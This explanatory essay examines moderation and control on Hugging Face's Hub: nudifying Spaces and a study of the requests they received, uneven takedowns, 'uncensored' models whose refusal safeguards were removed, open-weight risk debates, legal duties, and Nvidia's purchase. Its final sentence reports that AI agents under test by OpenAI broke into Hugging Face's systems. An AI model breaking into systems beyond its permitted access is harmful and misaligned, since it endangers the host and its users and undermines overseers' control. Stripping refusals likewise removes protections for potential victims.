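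The researchers also looked for safeguards in the Spaces' source code. They collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. About 3% checked their output, typically with a filter from Stable Diffusion that blocks explicit pictures. None checked the user's prompt or photograph. Reading the code could miss a filter in an external service that a Space calls, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

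To find out what people ask for, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error instead of a picture. The Spaces received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages in a week. A language model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The model labelled 73% as sexual. Of those, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 50 requests, targeted a minor. Few submissions showed anyone recognisable.

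Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but that is too confident. Every request failed, so users might have reworded the same request several times, and each version would have counted separately. The researchers recorded no account details, to protect privacy, so they could not tell how many users sent the requests. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, some users almost certainly came to the Hub to undress people, including children, in photographs.

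AI Forensics showed Hugging Face the findings before publication. Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's first questions about moderation, though some pages promoting "nudifying" services disappeared after WIRED asked. The company evidently replied later, because Senator Maggie Hassan cited a reply in a letter of 30 July, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. According to her letter, the company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers adopt safeguards and said it was working on the problem, but also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

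Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could do this easily. Both positions seem overstated. A Space can run almost any code, so no single filter would work for all of them. But Hugging Face could test the few hundred most popular image editors by hand, or refuse to promote those that lack a filter. It can also shut down a Space on its own servers, which stops the tool for everyone at once, whereas people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it after it is removed.

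Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many such tools it had identified and removed, and what prevented it from filtering them. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

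The European Parliament has approved a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. Stan (2026) noted in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the law targets apps, while the tools that undress people are further upstream, on the Hub. Bouchaud and Semenzin say the ban targets the companies that develop such systems and the people who misuse them, so it is uncertain how far it binds a host.

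### The charge of inconsistency

Critics object more to Hugging Face applying its rules unevenly than to the rules themselves. The Xi and Biden models are one example, and the half-completed removals of July 2025 are another. Stokel-Walker (2026) described a third in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. In October 2026, the company took down a model whose name indicated it was for cyberattacks, but it left up similar models, some by the same uploader, and did not explain why.

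In its defence, Hugging Face says it relies on its users. In its 2023 policy announcement, the company encouraged them to settle disputes with a repository's author in public, with staff "intervening only when necessary". In 2025 its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report anything they found.

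With three million models on the Hub, Hugging Face has to rely to some extent on reports, which would produce uneven results even if every decision were fair. But that doesn't explain why models stayed up after Transformer had sent the company their addresses. The Hub's size is also only a partial excuse, because a few repositories account for nearly all downloads and Hugging Face could review those first. This would miss likeness models with a few dozen downloads each. Hashes and bans on repeat uploaders would probably do more against those.

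### Copyright notices

Copyright complaints follow a more predictable process. ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* describes the steps, which come from American law. The rights holder emails a notice to Hugging Face. If the company removes the material, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the rights holder then has 14 business days to go to court. If the rights holder doesn't, Hugging Face may restore the material.

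In spring 2025 the Organization for Transformative Works used this process against a dataset of about 12.6 million fan fiction works. A user had scraped them from Archive of Our Own, the site the nonprofit runs. Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset. The uploader contested the notice and turned to other hosts.

A dataset of copied stories is an easy case for a copyright takedown because anyone can open it and find the text. The procedure helps a woman much less when a model has been trained to generate images of her. The photographers usually own the copyright in the training pictures, and she owns none in the model, so she depends on the content policy and how Hugging Face chooses to enforce it.

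### Whether a removal lasts

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very popular model, remained available on the Hub after its publisher withdrew it. Runway, the start-up that had released it there, deleted its repositories in August 2024 without a public explanation. The licence let anyone redistribute the model and Runway could not revoke it, so an account unconnected to the company put up a mirror. Around the start of 2025, Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads a month for the model on the Hub. Many of those requests were surely automated, but the software sending them could still find the files.

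Runway withdrew only its own copy, and that deletion alone was not a complaint that would require Hugging Face to remove the others. When Hugging Face itself blocks a model, as it did with GPT-4chan, people have to look elsewhere. Some will give up, but determined groups don't. Within about two months of Civitai's ban on likeness models, volunteers had uploaded at least 5,000 of the 50,000 deleted models to the Hub, along with software for uploading more.

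## The dispute over the Hub's role in spreading capable models

Removing a model from the Hub does not affect copies people have already downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off all its users as the developer of a closed model can. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

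Critics say the Hub makes it much easier for models to spread, giving dangerous capabilities to people who lack the skill or patience to put the pieces together themselves. Weights can spread without the Hub, as Meta's first LLaMA did in 2023 through a link on a message board. On the Hub, though, a user can search for a model by task, download it quickly and for free, and pick a version already compressed to fit a laptop. The Hub also hosts versions that people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Developers train chatbots to refuse to help with tasks such as cyberattacks, and a company that runs a closed model can also watch for misuse and ban the user. Neither safeguard applies to someone who runs an altered model at home.

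### Altered models on the trending page

On 28 October 2026, four of the 30 models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had names indicating that they no longer refuse requests, usually with the word "uncensored". The two most popular of the four were both based on Alibaba models. One, an image generator, had 2.18 million recent downloads. The other, a chatbot with 27 billion parameters, had 1.73 million, while Alibaba's own version had 7.52 million.

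Two altered versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had only about 27,000 and 9,000 downloads. The model has more than 700 billion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer, so hardware may currently limit the spread of the largest altered models more than any Hub rule does.

These counts record requests rather than users, and each of the altered chatbot's GGUF files counts separately. Even if each user accounted for 20 downloads, 1.73 million downloads would mean about 86,000 people, which is still a lot for one altered model.

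Download counts also don't record why people want "uncensored" models. Some want them for violent or sexual fiction, some for security testing, and some because ordinary chatbots refuse harmless questions. Others surely want help with crimes. No one verifies the "uncensored" label either, so a model with that label may still refuse some requests or answer them badly.

### The marginal-risk argument

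The academic argument about open release predates most of these models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that for some future models, the risks of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits. Users can remove safeguards, and a developer that discovers a flaw can't force a fix onto copies it doesn't control. The paper proposed other ways to get many of the same benefits, such as giving outside researchers access to a model without publishing its weights.

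Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that most warnings had failed to assess marginal risk, the harm that open release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. For a model that writes phishing emails, this means asking how much it adds to search engines, templates and closed chatbots, and whether spam filters would catch the emails anyway. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, but considerable for sexual images made without consent, because defences were weak. Journalists and researchers have since found likeness models and undressing tools on the Hub, which fits the second judgement well.

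The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, adopted the marginal-risk approach in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out in the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In its submission to the agency, Hugging Face (2024) called itself the most widely used platform for sharing machine-learning systems.

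Open models have since come much closer to closed ones. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. A finding of low marginal risk in 2024 rested partly on the models not being very good at hacking, so it doesn't automatically apply to a model as capable as Kimi K3.

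The comparison also becomes weaker over time, because each open release adds to what people can already do, and the next one looks harmless if it adds only a little more. Ten such releases could add up to a large increase in risk even though each one passed the test. A fixed starting point would avoid this, but someone would have to choose it.

Some of the original authors have moved towards practical questions. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), Casper, Seger, several of Kapoor's co-authors and others listed 16 unsolved technical problems. They accepted that people can modify open models at will, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, and asked what tests and safeguards could still help. Narayanan and Kapoor were more sceptical of control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that governments would struggle to enforce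 limits on who has AI, and that trying to do so would concentrate it in a few companies. They preferred to strengthen defences against attacks, whichever model the attacker uses.

Hugging Face's policy staff made a related argument to the White House in March 2025, saying that open and traceable systems are more secure because outsiders can inspect them. The argument has merit, since researchers with the weights can study a model's internals and repeat an experiment on a version that nobody will change or retire. A security team testing its own network may need a model that writes working attack code instead of refusing. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) notes that banks and retailers also like being able to keep their data on their own machines.

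But serious users, such as university laboratories, could fill in a form to get the weights, so most of these benefits don't depend on letting anybody download a model in one click without an account. The better argument for leaving the Hub alone is that restricting it might accomplish little, since people could turn to mirrors, file-sharing networks or China's ModelScope.

### What the law asks of the Hub

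The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, to act on valid reports and to tell uploaders why they removed something. It also bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. A model that is dangerous but legal falls outside these duties. Stricter rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, although visitors who download without an account could also count toward the threshold.

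The EU's AI Act puts duties on whoever develops a general-purpose model, including safety tests for the most powerful models. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 treat the developer that uploads a model as responsible, not the site that hosts it. Someone who modifies another developer's model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. People who make "uncensored" versions need far less than that, so the act mostly doesn't cover them either.

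American law requires even less of platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what users post, though whether it applies to model weights is unsettled. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement covers a fake nude posted on the Hub, but not the model that made it.

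Congress could require more, but the Constitution might limit how much. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### Could the Hub serve as a control point?

Hugging Face could still do more, either voluntarily or under a future law. It already scans files for malware, so it could also test what models can do. The Hub gains about 2,500 public models a day, and running a large model takes expensive hardware, so Hugging Face could not test every model thoroughly. But it could test the few thousand that people actually download, and hold back new releases from major laboratories until it had the results.

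However, tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out. A model could pass and then become dangerous after someone fine-tunes it. A test for hacking ability would also flag the models that cybersecurity defenders want.

A second option is to gate models by capability. Anyone could download an ordinary chatbot, but users would have to identify themselves to download one that scored highly on tests of cyberattack ability, for example. Only the developer has the files before release, so a gate in the first hours might keep the number of copies small, but it would protect very little once one approved user had reposted the files elsewhere. Moonshot could also avoid the gate entirely by publishing on ModelScope.

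Hugging Face's servers log requests, but the company could keep better records by requiring an account for every download. Investigators could then learn who had downloaded a model later used in an attack. The list would be long and consist mostly of innocent people, and the attacker might not be on it, having used a false name or got the files from a friend. The company would also have to store a detailed history of what millions of people download, which is a privacy risk.

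Removing a particular model on official notice is the easiest measure to put into practice. Hugging Face could use file hashes to find exact copies across the Hub and block them within hours, though this would miss altered copies. The company would also need to know which authorities to obey. An informal request from a ministry that dislikes a model is different from a court order, and a host with users in nearly every country would get many such requests.

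How useful controls on the Hub are depends on who causes the harm. A state-backed hacking group needs only one copy of a model and will find it. Undressing tools cause harm through large numbers of casual users, many of whom wouldn't search file-sharing networks or install unfamiliar software, so small obstacles could prevent a lot of that abuse. The Hub therefore looks like a useful control point for the harms where Kapoor and colleagues found the highest marginal risk, but a poor one for the national-security threats that dominate debate in Washington.

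### Washington in the summer of 2026

American officials considered several ways to restrict open weights that summer but had imposed no general restriction by mid-October. An earlier export rule on model weights, which the government issued in January 2025 and withdrew in May, deliberately excluded models whose weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes this exclusion as broad.

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the dispute. Four days later, Axios reported that US officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese AI without banning it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had examined putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans can supply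 to a foreign organisation. It isn't obvious that a listing would stop anyone from downloading files a laboratory has already published.

SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and threatened sanctions. The most important proposal for the Hub was a possible executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Because these were among the Hub's most popular models, Hugging Face would have had to remove them or accept an unknown legal risk.

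Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, signed a letter against broad restrictions. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for example, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

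Under an executive order from June, the White House was setting up voluntary safety tests for powerful models before release. On 4 August, officials told companies that American open-weight models would be exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would be tested. This was odd, since a developer can withdraw a closed model if the tests miss something.

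The administration may have noticed. Nine days later, PYMNTS, citing WIRED, reported that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. A national security technology strategy followed on 20 August and named 15 critical areas. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages.

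By mid-October, the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for allegedly copying American models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This milder proposal would not affect the Hub, but it would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, calls the proposal a "name and shame" campaign and says it was unclear whether it was gaining support.

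Restrictions could also come from China. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models. If it adopts them, the Hub could lose many of its strongest new releases even if the United States does not act.

### Who controls the host

China's government has blocked the Hub since 2023. Users there rely on mirror sites and on ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, while Chinese laboratories keep publishing on the Hub for users elsewhere. The block evidently didn't prevent these laboratories from building some of the most downloaded models in the world. But it is only a partial test of what a ban could do, because the government left domestic hosts free to distribute the same kinds of models.

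On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annualised revenue. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia less than a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026). Hugging Face's investors include AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, which all make chips that compete with Nvidia's.

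The Hub's neutrality is a large part of what Nvidia is paying for. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that many developers use the Hub because it works with rival chips and with any cloud provider. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that developers would go on choosing their own models, clouds and hardware, and that the Hub would not require Nvidia's chips.

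An owner could keep all of those promises and still run the Hub in its own favor, for instance by ranking models that run best on its chips higher in search results, or by making its hardware the default. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). At the end of October, the department had not made a "second request", the formal demand for information that opens an in-depth merger review, according to the Taiwanese site yam News. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

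Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a successor, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded by restating his commitment to open-source AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described Nvidia's strategy as uncertain now that the company has lost its leading advocate of open models. Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator includes three of Huang's four promises but omits the one about not requiring Nvidia's chips, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026).

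The purchase could affect moderation as well as competition. Nvidia profits from selling chips that people use to run open models, so it has little commercial reason to restrict downloads. But it needs US government licences to sell its most advanced chips in some countries, which gives Washington more leverage over it than over a small independent company. The filing includes a promise that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. Taken literally, that would rule out restricting access to models based on their capabilities, along with most of the other controls that critics want.

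Whoever owns the Hub will have to defend it, because a central host is a target for attackers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.
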